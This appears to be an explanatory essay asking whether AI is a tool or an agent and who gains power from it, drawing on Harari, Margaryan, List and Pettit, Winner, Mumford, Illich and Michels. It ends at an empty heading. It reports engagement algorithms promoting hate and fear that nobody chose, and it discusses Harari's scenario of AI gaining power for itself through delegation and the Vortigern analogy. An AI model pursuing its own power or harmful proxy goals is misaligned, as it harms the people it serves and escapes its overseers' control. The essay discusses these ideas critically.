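# Is AI a tool that empowers people, or an agent that empowers itself and organisations?

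## What it means to call AI a tool or an agent

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the capacity of computers and robots to do things that people associate with human or animal intelligence, such as playing chess, planning a route, holding a conversation or driving a car. Writers disagree about whether to class AI systems as tools or agents. A tool, such as a hammer, is an artefact that has no goals of its own and acts only as part of a user's action. An agent represents its surroundings and acts on them to pursue its goals. People are agents, and some political theorists say that companies and states are too. The choice of word matters because those who call AI a tool usually expect it to extend what people can do, while those who call it an agent often expect it to take power from people.

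The historian Yuval Noah Harari, author of *Sapiens* and *Nexus*, is a prominent defender of the agent view. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AI is "not just another tool" but an agent, and compared it to a knife that can decide by itself whether to cut salad or commit murder (transcript in Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). He had earlier said on *The Daily Show* that people have created something that "can potentially take power away from us". Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School and a visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to that remark in *AI is not an agent* (August 2025). She calls it an erroneous but increasingly dominant way of thinking and says that AI is a tool.

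In the interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari argues that people decide what a printing press prints and which cities an atom bomb hits, but an AI system can start to make such decisions itself. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for a bookseller, he adds that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it. He expects AI to gain power through delegation, which means handing a decision or task to another actor, human or artificial, rather than through a robot revolt. In his account, banks delegate loan decisions, employers delegate hiring, and armies delegate the choice of targets, until people no longer understand the systems that govern them. Antena 3's *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial*, a Romanian report on his interview with The Economist, says he predicts that AI systems will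 take control within ten years but adds that this is not inevitable.

### Margaryan's three framings

Margaryan thinks people talk about AI in three ways. Some treat it as a competitor that rivals human abilities and will displace people from their jobs and creative work. She puts Harari in this group, along with transhumanists who see humans as imperfect machines that need upgrading. Others treat AI as a collaborator and speak of "hybrid intelligence" or human-AI teams, which credits both the person and the machine with agency. Margaryan finds this deeply problematic. She cites critics who argue that collaboration requires partners with comparable capacities for intentional action and moral responsibility, which present AI systems lack. She defends the third framing, AI as a tool that a person uses to act on something in order to reach a goal they have chosen.

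Her argument depends on a demanding account of agency. She writes that an agent acts with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity, the same four properties that the psychologist Albert Bandura had proposed. Bandura (2007) explains in *Reflections on an Agentic Theory of Human Behavior* that people form intentions that include plans (intentionality), set goals and anticipate likely outcomes (forethought), hold themselves to personal standards and feel satisfaction or self-censure (self-reactiveness), and examine their own abilities and the meaning of what they pursue (self-reflectiveness).

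Bandura, however, was describing human agency. A list of what is special about human beings will probably exclude dogs and newborn children, so it is not surprising that it also excludes language models. Margaryan states that machines currently lack these features but does not examine each one, which would have been useful because some are harder to achieve than others. A program that plans several moves ahead has at least something resembling forethought, but it is much less clear what it would take for a program to have a sense of self-worth.

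Her position is also partly a recommendation. She describes AI as an advanced tool that should remain under human control, and she cites the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas for the view that developers should build AI as intelligent tools and not as proxies for human agency. Recommending this would be pointless if AI could only ever be a tool.

### How much an agent needs

The political philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit work with a much lighter definition. In their book *Group Agency* (2011), which Dai (2024) quotes in *Beyond Personhood*, an agent is a system that has three features:

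- it has states that represent how things are in its environment;
- it has states that specify how it requires things to be;
- it can process both, and it intervenes when the environment fails to match what it requires.

Dai, a computer scientist at Berkeley, applies List and Pettit's definition of agency to a robot arm that is told to move a bowl to the sink. A camera image and a trained model represent where the bowl is, and the instruction supplies the goal. The bowl is still on the table, so the arm picks it up and moves it. That is enough to meet the definition, and the arm needs no human values to do so. An ordinary knife meets none of the conditions. Dai thinks a capable language model arguably meets all of them, because its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal activity represent the world and the conversation, the user's prompt and the model's later training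 supply the motivation, and the text it produces is the intervention.

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) defines an intentional agent as an entity that can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. Beliefs are only representations of what things are like, and desires are representations of a target or rankings of possible targets. On those definitions, he sees good reasons to regard many AI systems as agents.

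The obvious objection is that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", Emily Bender and colleagues' 2021 phrase for a system that merely produces statistically fitting text. Such a model may answer the same question differently when the wording changes, which suggests that it has no stable belief behind its answers. List replies, following the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, that accurate internal representations might be very useful for predicting text, so training for prediction could produce them as a by-product. Whether it does is largely an empirical question. He cites an experiment in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) found representations of place and time inside language models that held up when they varied the prompt, including individual artificial neurons that encoded coordinates. This is decent evidence that models represent things, but it doesn't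 show whether a model has goals that last from one conversation to the next, which matter more for questions about power.

A sceptic may still say that talk of goals is only a convenient way of describing a machine. List answers that a system can have more than one correct description. A neuroscientist can describe a voter in terms of firing neurons, and it remains true that the voter chose a party. If we cannot explain well what a system does without mentioning its goals, he takes that as evidence that the goals are real. (He stops short of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who sometimes treats the usefulness of the description as the very definition of agency.)

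Whether AI counts as an agent depends on the definition. A leading AI textbook, which Kuipers (2012) quotes in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, which would include a thermostat. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports that philosophers disagree about whether agency requires prior intention. Dai sets out a more demanding "volitional" view, drawn from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which an agent actively makes decisions in accordance with its own internal desires. Dai argues that no AI system is an agent in that sense, and that in ethical matters it is better to see AI as the outcome of a political process among the people who build it.

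Much of the disagreement between Harari and Margaryan is about what "agent" means. List and Pettit call the robot arm an agent and Margaryan calls it a tool, but neither side is wrong about robot arms. Calling a machine an agent need not excuse its makers, though the worry that it does also drives some of the disagreement. List and Pettit hold an agent responsible only if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can judge the options, and has the control needed to choose between them. Dai doubts that AI systems have that control, so even on the light definition, an AI system can be an agent while people remain responsible.

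The less demanding definition of an agent is more useful for questions about power, because a chess program can beat a grandmaster and a company can corner a market without any sense of self-worth.

### How a language model becomes an AI agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text that is likely to follow. Developers turn it into an AI agent by adding a goal, access to software, and a program that runs the model in a loop. Suppose the goal is to find out why a shop's website rejects some payments and fix the problem. The program sends the model this goal and a list of permitted commands, which are to read a file, edit a file, or run a test. The model produces a command, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. If the result is an error message, the next command may open the file it mentions. After an edit, the model produces the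 command to run the test again. The loop continues until the test passes, it reaches its step limit, or somebody stops it.

An AI system's controller is the person or organisation that sets its goal and permissions and can stop it. The system is an AI agent if it acts without the controller approving each step. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) describes agency in similar functional terms, as generating actions towards an objective from information about the environment, which requires a model of how actions relate to outcomes. Neither description requires the system to be conscious.

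The same language model can also sit in a chat window, where a person reads each answer and decides what to do with it. This use is much closer to a tool, and the charity researcher Holden Karnofsky calls a system that stays in that role "tool AI". Whether a system acts as an agent therefore depends on how people set it up as well as on the model. In *AI is not a Tool*, Van Biezen (2025) concludes that AI can no longer be assumed to be a "dumb tool" because people increasingly delegate decisions to it. His study is conceptual and has no data of its own, but the loop illustrates his point, since the controller picks the goal and leaves the intermediate decisions to the system.

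### Who gains power

"Power" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. *Power to* is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, while *power over* is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. A carpenter who buys an electric saw gains *power to*, and nobody else has to lose anything. If one firm owned every saw in the country and could switch them off, it would have *power over* carpenters. Empowerment is an increase in *power to*. In the mathematical literature, the word means a measure of how many outcomes an actor can bring about. A power shift is a lasting change in the relative power of people, organisations and AI systems.

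A technology can let people do more while also shifting power away from them. Harari's interviewer quotes Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, about the internet: "Everyone can build a website, but there is only one Google." Billions of people can do more than before, yet a few companies have gained power relative to them.

What kind of thing an AI system is, and who gains power from it, are therefore separate questions. The table crosses them.

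| | The user gains | An organisation gains | The system gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Used as a tool** | A tenant has a chatbot explain a lawyer's letter, then writes her own reply | An army has AI point out possible targets; analysts check each one and soldiers fire | (empty) |
| **Acts as an agent** | An AI agent builds and tests a website for a shopkeeper who cannot program | A social media company's algorithm pursues longer visits, by means that nobody at the company chose | Hypothetical: an AI system with legal personhood owns property and runs a business |

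The tenant and the shopkeeper are invented but ordinary cases. The army example comes from Harari's account of Israel's use of AI in Gaza. Some of the people he spoke to say that analysts check every target thoroughly. Others say that the army bombs what the system picks out, with very little human oversight. Harari is not sure whom to believe and suspects that practice varied over the war. If the second group is right, the example belongs nearer the bottom row, because soldiers would be carrying out a choice the system had made, though the army gains power in either case.

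Harari uses social media algorithms as an example of what happens when companies release an agent. Companies told their algorithms to increase the time people spend on the site. The algorithms found that hate, fear and greed hold attention, and promoted them, though nobody had told them to. Harari blames the result for endangering American democracy, a large claim for which the interview offers no measurements. But even by his account, the algorithms surprised the companies and still made them money, because the companies used the extra attention to place advertisements. The example shows an agent adding to an organisation's power, and gives little support to the idea that AI takes power for itself.

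Harari discusses AI empowering itself as a future possibility. At Davos he asked leaders whether their countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons, which could then hold property, file lawsuits and run businesses. He also told the story of Vortigern, a fifth-century British king who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, liked the country and took it over. They were agents from the start, but at first the king benefited from their actions. An AI agent could in principle shift in the same way from empowering the people or organisations it works for to empowering itself, though the analogy doesn't show how likely that is.

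The cell for a tool that itself gains power is empty by definition. A tool acts only as part of somebody's action, so any ability it adds belongs to the person or organisation that acts with it. Margaryan warns that people may come to depend on AI. Dependence on a tool does create power over its users, but whoever can change or withdraw the tool holds that power. Margaryan makes nearly the same point when she cites the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, who argues that agency that appears to pass to machines more accurately passes to those who design and control them. The empty cell is little reassurance, though, because a system that began to gain power for itself would no longer be a tool, even if its owners still called it one.

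## Technology studies on whether tools are neutral

The instrumental view holds that technology is neutral and that its effects depend only on how people use it. A knife can peel an orange or kill somebody, and on this view the person holding it deserves all the praise or blame. When Harari warns about a knife that makes the choice by itself, he assumes that ordinary knives are neutral. Many philosophers and historians of technology doubt that even ordinary tools are neutral. Their examples are mostly bridges, factory machines and farm equipment, which hardly anyone would call agents, so they are a good test of whether a thing without goals can still shift power.

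### The case for neutrality

People who hold the instrumental view seldom defend it explicitly, according to Heyndels (2023), who names the philosopher Joseph Pitt as a clear exception. In his 2014 article "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill", Pitt claims that technological artefacts do not contain values. He grants that people build things with ends in mind. But he defines a value as an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates a person or group to act, and a gun doesn't endorse anything.

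In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller reconstructs Pitt's argument against the claim that artefacts contain values. If they did in any interesting sense, people could identify the values by examining the artefacts. Pitt argues that people can't, so the claim is either false or trivial. He imagines the drawings for a road bridge and asks where the value is on them. A critic could point to the number for the clearance under the bridge. But the drawings also give other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt sees no principled reason to call one a human value and another a measurement. He adds that the same object means different things to different people. A university president may value a football stadium for its prestige, while a player values it as a step towards a professional career, and examining the stadium doesn't show whose value it contains.

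Pitt's position is stronger than the slogan about guns suggests, because it doesn't deny that technology has effects. *On Guns and other Devices* objects that a society where guns circulate freely differs from one that strictly controls them. Pitt's defenders can agree, and say that the societies differ in what people are able to do, while the values remain those of the people. An essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies points out that neutrality is a comfortable conclusion for engineers, since it seems to absolve them of responsibility for the harm their inventions do. That is a reason to be suspicious of the conclusion, but it doesn't refute it.

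Miller thinks that artefacts can embody values, and he proposes a test. An artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and nothing else would reasonably justify those features. In an example about AI hardware, he repeats a claim that the iPhone XS uses a processor with a built-in neural engine to recognise selfies and blur wrinkles. If part of that chip were useful for nothing else, he says, it would embody social and aesthetic values. The test is harder to apply than it looks. Miller also mentions city benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from sleeping on them. But the bars may also help an old man to stand up, in which case the bench fails the test.

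Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, also reject Pitt's thesis and argue that builders should take moral values into account from the start. The dispute is about whether artifacts contain values, but a bridge could keep people away from a beach whether or not it contains any. To find out who gains power, it is more useful to look at what a technology does to the people around it.

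### Designs that settle disputes

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner uses "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people. He claims that the design of a device can settle a dispute within a community and, more controversially, that some technologies require or favour a particular form of authority.

A machine's design can settle a dispute, as it did at Cyrus McCormick II's reaper works in Chicago. In the mid-1880s McCormick was fighting the National Union of Iron Molders, whose members had *power over* him only as long as he depended on their skill. He spent an estimated $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines that unskilled workers could operate, so he no longer needed the skilled men who had organised the union. The machines made worse castings than the old process, at a higher cost, and he stopped using them after three years.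 By then the union was gone. Winner takes the story from the historian Robert Ozanne.

Pitt could rightly say that the purpose was McCormick's and the machine was only his means. But the design also mattered, because a moulding machine that needed skilled operators would have been no use to him.

Winner's tomato harvester case involves no such plan. From the late 1940s, researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cuts the plants and shakes off the fruit in a single pass. Crews of pickers used to go through the field three or four times. Breeders supplied tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could survive the shaking. Studies in California estimated that the machine saved about five to seven dollars a ton, but it cost more than $50,000. If that saving doesn't already allow for the machine's price, a grower had to harvest roughly 7,000 to 10,000 tons before it paid for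 itself, which a big farm could do much sooner than a small one.

The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while production rose substantially. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner says that, as far as he knows, nobody has called this a plot, and two researchers he cites, William Friedland and Amy Barton, say the developers did not want to concentrate the industry. He blames decades of agricultural research at public universities that tended to favour large agribusiness. California Rural Legal Assistance, acting for farmworkers and others, sued the university for spending tax money on a handful of private interests. The university replied that this reasoning would require it to give up all research with any practical application.

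These figures compare the industry before and after the harvester, and Winner doesn't estimate how many growers would have quit anyway. But ordinary turnover is hard to accept as the explanation for a fall of 85 per cent in roughly a decade while production was rising, and the machine's price explains why large farms benefited more. The harvester would fail Miller's test, because every part of it can be justified as a way to harvest tomatoes cheaply. A machine can evidently shift a good deal of power without embodying any value its makers would be embarrassed to admit.

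Winner thinks that decisions about a technology's features may matter as much as the decision whether to adopt it at all. When designers added electronic sorters to the harvester, they changed its effects on wealth and power again. The historian David Noble compared two ways to automate machine tools, both using similar components. In one, the machine records and repeats a skilled machinist's movements. In the other, it follows a program that somebody can write away from the shop floor. Managers who chose the program needed the machinist's knowledge less. Winner says the best time to argue about such choices is early, because money, equipment and habit soon make them very hard to reverse.

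### The Long Island bridges

Winner's most famous example is also his least reliable. Robert Moses, who built much of New York's road and park system between the 1920s and the 1970s, built about two hundred low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. Some leave as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, and buses were twelve feet tall. Winner, following Robert Caro's biography of Moses, says that Moses chose the height to keep buses off the parkways, and so keep out the poor and Black New Yorkers who would have taken them to his park at Jones Beach. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach. The story spread widely, and the French sociologist Bruno Latour (2022) retold it in a column for the design magazine Domus.

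In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, the sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999) writes that, as far as he can tell, the claim about Moses's motive rests on two interviews by Caro. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and the other was with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who had measured a bridge with a yardstick and inferred the rest. Koppelman told Caro about it almost half a century after the parkways were built.

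Joerges's more damaging finding is that American parkways barred buses, trucks and other commercial vehicles anyway, with only one exception he knows of from the period, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Moses could therefore hardly have let buses onto his parkways, and raising the bridges would have cost a great deal for no purpose. People without cars could also reach the coast by ordinary roads or by the railway, which had run from Manhattan to Long Island since 1877. According to the Canadian Centre for Architecture's *Talking About Devious Design*, historians of American urban planning reject the story, though scholars still cite it as a parable.

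Joerges still calls Moses a "structural racist", as he says practically everyone in the East Coast establishment was at the time. He quotes a 1951 report in which Moses wrote that an 80-cent one-way fare was driving low-income families to the overcrowded beach at Coney Island. The fare is better evidence of how power worked here than the bridges are. A ban on buses, a veto and a ticket price could keep poor people away without low bridges. A later commissioner could quickly repeal a bus ban but would have had to rebuild the bridges. So if Moses did order low bridges for the reason Caro gives, they would have made the exclusion last longer, which is a smaller role than Winner gives them.

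Joerges concludes from this case that built things in general get their power from the rights attached to them, such as rights to own or enter a space, and only rarely from their shape. This goes too far the other way, because McCormick already had the right to hire whom he liked, and it did him little good until he had a machine that unskilled workers could run.

### Technologies that favour a form of authority

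In an 1872 essay that Winner discusses, Friedrich Engels argues that workers who gained their own cotton mill through a revolution would still have to obey somebody. The thread passes through several operations in different rooms, the steam engine sets the pace, and the mill stops if people come and go as they please. Engels concludes that the machinery of a big factory is more despotic than the small capitalists who used to own factories.

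Engels thinks the technology *requires* this authority. Winner separates Engels's claim from a weaker one, that a technology is strongly *compatible* with some arrangement, as advocates say solar power is with local democracy. He also asks whether the authority stays inside the system or spreads to the society around it. The atom bomb is his clearest case of a requirement inside the system, because under any government only a rigid chain of command can control it safely.

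Plutonium is his example of how authority might spread. If power stations ran on recycled plutonium, terrorists or criminals might steal some, and the state would have a reason to vet workers, tap telephones and plant informers. The legal scholar Russell Ayres thought that after a theft the case for "literally turning the country upside down" would be overwhelming. On this account, the authorities gain power because few people can reject measures justified by such a danger.

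Karl Marx, however, looked at the same kind of factory as Engels and expected modern industry to end the old division of labour by technical means. Winner mentions worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia and car assembly teams in Sweden, which suggest that large factories can run with less hierarchy. He contrasts these with the work of the business historian Alfred Chandler, who showed that salaried managers could coordinate a railway but small family firms mostly couldn't. Winner thinks the evidence shows that central control suits many large systems, but not that they need it. He also observes that even a ship, Plato's example of something that needs a captain, needs only a caretaker when it is out of service at the dock.

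### Obedience and dependence

In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, the American historian Lewis Mumford (1964) divides technology into two traditions. Democratic technics is small-scale production that the craftsman or farmer directs, with or without machines. Authoritarian technics began around the fourth millennium BC, when kings organised thousands of people into armies of workers and soldiers. Mumford calls these armies machines with human parts.

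Human parts sometimes disobeyed the king. Even the Roman Empire found it practical to leave conquered villages a good deal of autonomy once they had paid their taxes. Mumford believes that automation has removed this weakness, because the new parts have no purposes of their own that might conflict with orders. Automation could do to everybody whose cooperation a ruler used to need what McCormick did to one union. On this account, machines are dangerous precisely because they are tools, since they add to the power of whoever is in charge without being able to disobey.

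Mumford also explains why people put up with the modern system. They get a wide share of its goods, including food, housing, transport and entertainment, on condition that they accept what it provides and ask for nothing else, a bargain he calls a "magnificent bribe". People gain *power to* do many things but lose their say over how the system runs. He presents this as a warning and offers no measurements. Some of his classifications also fit less well now. He grouped computers with nuclear bombs and space rockets, which made sense in 1964, when a computer belonged to a large organisation, but somebody writing a novel on a laptop looks more like his craftsman.

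In *Tools for Conviviality*, the priest and social critic Ivan Illich (1973) argued that the same tool could first help people and later make them dependent. He used "tool" broadly enough to include hospitals and schools, and called a society "convivial" if its modern technologies served individuals rather than managers. He thought every enterprise had a natural scale, and that growing past a certain point would first frustrate the purpose people built it for and then threaten society.

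Illich's main example is medicine, which he says passed two watersheds. Around 1913, a patient with a standard disease began to have a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a trained doctor. Some new treatments were simple, and diabetics could soon inject their own insulin. But the simpler the tools became, the more the medical profession insisted on a monopoly over them. It lengthened training and defined more conditions as needing a specialist. Mothers, aunts and neighbours stopped caring for the sick, which raised demand for doctors faster than the profession could meet it. Illich puts the second watershed in the mid-1950s, when medicine had begun to create new kinds of disease.

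Ill Will's *Illich as Revolutionary* explains that tools which cross the second watershed become what Illich calls "radical monopolies" and begin to "paralyze autonomous action". Similarly, Illich says that transport tends to become compulsory once vehicles pass a certain speed. Power moves to whoever controls access, as it would to a platform that could block its users' AI agents.

Illich dates the first watershed by the odds of getting an effective treatment, which a historian could check. He has no such measure for the second. He says that professional medicine had become a major threat to health, and cites drug-resistant microbes and damage from prenatal X-rays, but doesn't weigh these harms against the lives that doctors saved in the same years. His point about dependence doesn't need the claim about health, because a kidney machine can keep a patient alive and still leave her entirely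 dependent on the people who run it. He also gives China as an example of a country reversing course. By its own account, it had trained a million lay health workers, or "barefoot doctors", in short courses. If that is right, much of the dependence came from rules about who could practise medicine, which people can change.

### Systems that nobody steers

Mumford says that modern technics has no king, and that even the managers and scientists who run it are trapped in the organisation they invented. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made this idea the centre of his work. He used "technique" to mean all the efficient methods in a society, including administration and propaganda as well as machines. He argued that once people agree to judge methods by efficiency, efficiency determines which one they choose, and those who prefer a less efficient method lose out to those who don't. Nobody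 chooses the overall result of these decisions, even though people make each one.

Winner had examined such theories in *Autonomous Technology: Technics-out-of-Control as a Theme in Political Thought* (1977). In his summary, they draw attention to the momentum of large systems and to "the adaptation of human ends to technical means". For example, a town builds a railway so that its people can travel, and comes to depend on it. Politicians then cannot ignore the need to keep the trains running. Workers who ask for a share in decisions are told that this is "no way to run a railroad", and eventually such demands sound unrealistic even to people who sympathise with them. Power passes to the managers and engineers who can say what the system requires, though they may also feel that they have no choice.

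This comes close to technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by an internal dynamic and then moulds society to fit. Winner rejects that idea as naive, because social and economic forces shape technologies too. He also rejects the opposite view, that only the social system matters, because it implies that one could study the harvester without examining the machine itself. The sociologist Steve Woolgar thinks Winner still concedes too much to determinism. According to Joerges, Woolgar objects that Winner treats one effect of a technology as definitive when people could reasonably dispute it. The history of the bridges story supports this objection, but it is weaker for the harvester because people can count the growers.

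The Chinese health workers and the disagreement between Marx and Engels are also hard for a strict determinist to explain. Even if Ellul is right that some systems grow with nobody in control, it wouldn't follow that those systems control themselves. A traffic jam can get longer even though every driver in it wants it to get shorter, and the jam has no goals of its own. Mumford describes a system that expands without limit, but he attributes the compulsion to human beings and dates it to before the invention of the wheel.

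### Things that act without wanting anything

Latour went further than any of these writers and said that artefacts act. One of his essays begins with a handwritten notice on a door: "The Groom Is On Strike, For God's Sake, Keep The Door Closed". The groom was an automatic door-closer that had broken. Visitors forget to shut doors, so the owner can try to train every visitor, pay a porter, or fit a closer that does the porter's job. The closer also treats some people worse than others, even if nobody intended it to. In a passage that Joerges quotes, Latour writes that such doors discriminate against very small and very old people, furniture removers and anyone carrying packages. Latour thinks sociologists who leave out the closer will miss part of what keeps the building in order.

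Latour makes a similar point about guns. According to a FutureLearn course page's summary of his account, when a person who wants revenge picks up a gun, the two together form a new actor with a new programme of action, which is to kill. Latour uses "programme of action" for both the intentions of people and the functions of artefacts, and deliberately doesn't distinguish between them. In *On Technical Mediation* (1994), he describes his aim as giving "activity back to objects". His account improves on Pitt's and on the slogan because it explains how a gun can change what an angry person does, by giving that person an option they didn't have before.

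Acting in this sense requires much less than having goals, and a door-closer, which is little more than a spring, falls well short of List and Pettit's conditions for an agent. If somebody wedges a chair against the door, a porter would move the chair, but the closer only keeps pushing. Even if we called the door's closed position a "goal", the closer would have only one way of reaching it and could not detect failure.

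Likewise, the harvesters would have done nothing if California's small growers had pooled their money to share machines, or if the state had taxed harvesters so heavily that growers stopped using them. The large growers might have hired lawyers. Something that pursues power responds when people try to take its power away, and no machine does so in the cases from Winner, Mumford, Illich or Latour. If anyone in those cases pursued power, it was the people who owned or managed the machines.

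These older arguments fit autonomous weapons less well. The IEET essay remarks that guns only make certain killings more likely, while autonomous weapons can kill people by themselves. A weapon that detects a target, loses it and searches again meets List and Pettit's conditions for agency, which a rifle doesn't. Latour counts both as actors, which hides this difference. But the weapon's goal is still to hit the kind of target an army has specified, so this agent, too, adds to the power of the organisation that deploys it.

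## Political theory on states and companies as artificial agents

People create armies to act for them, just as they create the autonomous weapons that armies deploy. Political theorists disagree about whether armies, states and companies are only instruments of the people who run them, or agents with beliefs and goals of their own. Their arguments bear on AI because organisations have a much longer record of gaining power than AI systems do, sometimes over the people they exist to serve.

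### Hobbes's artificial person

At the start of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes compares living bodies to machines, with the heart as a spring, the nerves as strings and the joints as wheels. He reasons that if a watch that moves by itself has artificial life, then people can make an artificial animal, and even an artificial man. He calls the state an "Artificiall Man", larger and stronger than a natural one, which people make for their own protection.

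In Hobbes's account, people create the state by agreement. Each person promises all the others to let one ruler or assembly act on behalf of everyone. The ruler's decisions then count as the decisions of everyone, including those who disagree, and a treaty still binds the state after the king who signed it has died. Hobbes calls the result an artificial person. In *The Handover*, David Runciman (2023) explains that "person" comes from a word for a mask, and that the wearer and the mask together form something more than either alone.

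Runciman, a professor of politics at Cambridge, asks whether this makes the state an early form of AI. The historian George Dyson comes close to saying so, reading the Leviathan as a diffuse artificial organism that works somewhat like a brain. Runciman disagrees, because Hobbes never says that the state has its own intelligence. Hobbes wrote in the wake of the English Civil War and the Thirty Years War, and he thought that groups were usually stupider than the people in them. He preferred monarchy, though he knew that the monarch might be an idiot. The state therefore had to work whoever was in charge, so that a king's decision to go to war would move an army even if he thought no better than anyone else.

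On Hobbes's account, the state has enormous *power over* its subjects but gets its beliefs and goals from whoever rules it. List and Pettit make the stronger claim that an organisation can have beliefs and goals that few or none of its members share.

### The case that groups are agents

When people say that Microsoft intends to raise its profits, they may just mean that its managers do. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, answers with the same argument that he uses for AI systems:

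- We cannot make sense of what certain organisations do unless we treat them as agents.
- If we cannot explain a thing's behaviour without crediting it with some property, we have a provisional reason to believe that it really has that property.
- So we have a provisional reason to believe that these organisations really are agents.

List draws on social science to argue that we need group agents in our explanations. Economists model a firm as a rational actor that maximises profit, and List remarks that a firm may fit this description better than any human does. Scholars of international relations often model the Cold War as a game between two players, the United States and the Soviet Union. List applies his argument only to organised groups. Treating the pedestrians in a street as one agent makes nothing clearer, and when workers strike together, the agents are still the individual workers.

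Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields because they cannot explain certain phenomena without them, and List gives the same kind of reason for believing that firms have goals. He calls this reason provisional because a better theory might explain firms' behaviour without referring to goals.

Economics already has such a rival theory. In a well-known 1976 paper, Michael Jensen and William Meckling described the firm as a legal fiction, a set of contracts between people who each pursue their own interests, and compared its behaviour to that of a market. If they are right, economists can explain firms without attributing goals to them. International relations does not give List's argument much more support. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, complains that many theorists in the field assume that states are agents without defending the assumption, and that some quietly concede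 that nobody should take it too seriously. List's argument therefore needs better support than the habits of social scientists, and a puzzle about voting provides some.

### A board that disagrees with its directors

Suppose a bakery has three directors. They agree that it should open a second shop if there is enough demand and the bakery can afford the rent, and otherwise not. They disagree about whether these conditions are met.

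| | Is there enough demand? | Can we afford the rent? | Should we open the shop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adams** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Brown** | Yes | No | No |
| **Chen** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (2–1) |

The majority votes are inconsistent even though each director's views are consistent. Most directors accept that there is demand, and most accept that the bakery can afford the rent, but most reject the conclusion that they all agree would follow if both were true.

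The board could vote only on whether to open the shop, but it would then reject the plan without an agreed reason. It could instead vote on demand and rent and let the conclusion follow, but the bakery would then open a shop that two of its three directors think it shouldn't open. With a third requirement, such as finding enough staff, the bakery can even adopt a plan that every director opposes. This happens if each director thinks a different requirement fails, because each requirement still passes by two votes to one.

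List and Pettit proved that this problem is general. When questions are logically linked, no voting rule that counts every member equally and treats every question alike can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers. So to be consistent, a group must sometimes hold a view on a question that doesn't match its members' views on that question. List says the members' attitudes together still determine the group's, but not one proposition at a time.

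This is a good argument against working out what a company believes by counting its directors' opinions. It is weaker evidence that the company has a will of its own, because the directors chose the voting procedure and can change it. If the chair wants the new shop, she only has to hold votes on rent and demand and none on the shop itself, so the bakery's apparent independence from its directors would be the chair's power over them.

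### How organisations gain power for themselves

An organisation has some advantages over a person, whether or not it has a mind. It need not die, and Runciman points out that the Catholic Church has lasted two millennia. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes how the law came to treat companies as persons that can hold assets, make contracts, sue, and outlast any of their members. A rich woman's heirs may divide her fortune when she dies, but a company keeps its factories, patents and cash after its founder's death, and can use the profits to buy more.

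This matters more because organisations don't always do what their members or owners want. The sociologist Robert Michels made the classic argument for this in *Political Parties* (1911). He looked mainly at the German Social Democrats, a party he had belonged to, because a socialist party that believed in democracy seemed least likely to be ruled by a few.

Michels's iron law of oligarchy describes how officials come to control the party that hired them. A party with hundreds of thousands of members cannot call a meeting whenever it has to answer a letter, so it hires officials. They learn to negotiate and draft laws, and they control the party's newspapers and money. Most members stay away from meetings and are glad that somebody else does the work. Before long the members cannot easily replace the officials, who have a salary and don't want to go back to the factory. The officials become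 cautious, since a failed strike or a police ban could destroy the party, and keeping the organisation alive gradually replaces the goal it was founded for.

It isn't quite a law. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described an American printers' union where two parties competed for office and members regularly voted their leaders out. But the three researchers chose that union because it was so unusual.

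Economists study a related difficulty, the principal-agent problem. "Agent" here has its older legal sense of someone who acts for another person, the principal. Shareholders hire managers to make money for them, but the managers know more about the business and may prefer a bigger company, a bigger salary or a quieter life. Jensen and Meckling explain the temptation by looking at who bears the cost. A manager who owns the whole company bears the full cost of a private jet, while one who owns 5 per cent bears only 5 cents of every dollar and the other shareholders bear the rest. Shareholders can audit the manager or pay her in shares, but both remedies cost money and neither works perfectly. Voters have much the same problem with ministers, and ministers with civil servants.

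Erskine reports that many scholars long regarded intergovernmental organisations as mere instruments of their member states, though a growing number now see them as actors in their own right. This parallels the dispute over whether AI is a tool or an agent.

In these accounts, most of the power that an organisation gains "for itself" goes to particular people, such as party officials or managers. Michels adds that these people protect the organisation out of private interest, so it behaves as if it wanted to survive. His mechanism doesn't apply directly to an AI agent, which earns no salary and has no factory job to return to if it loses its position.

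### States and companies as the makers of AI

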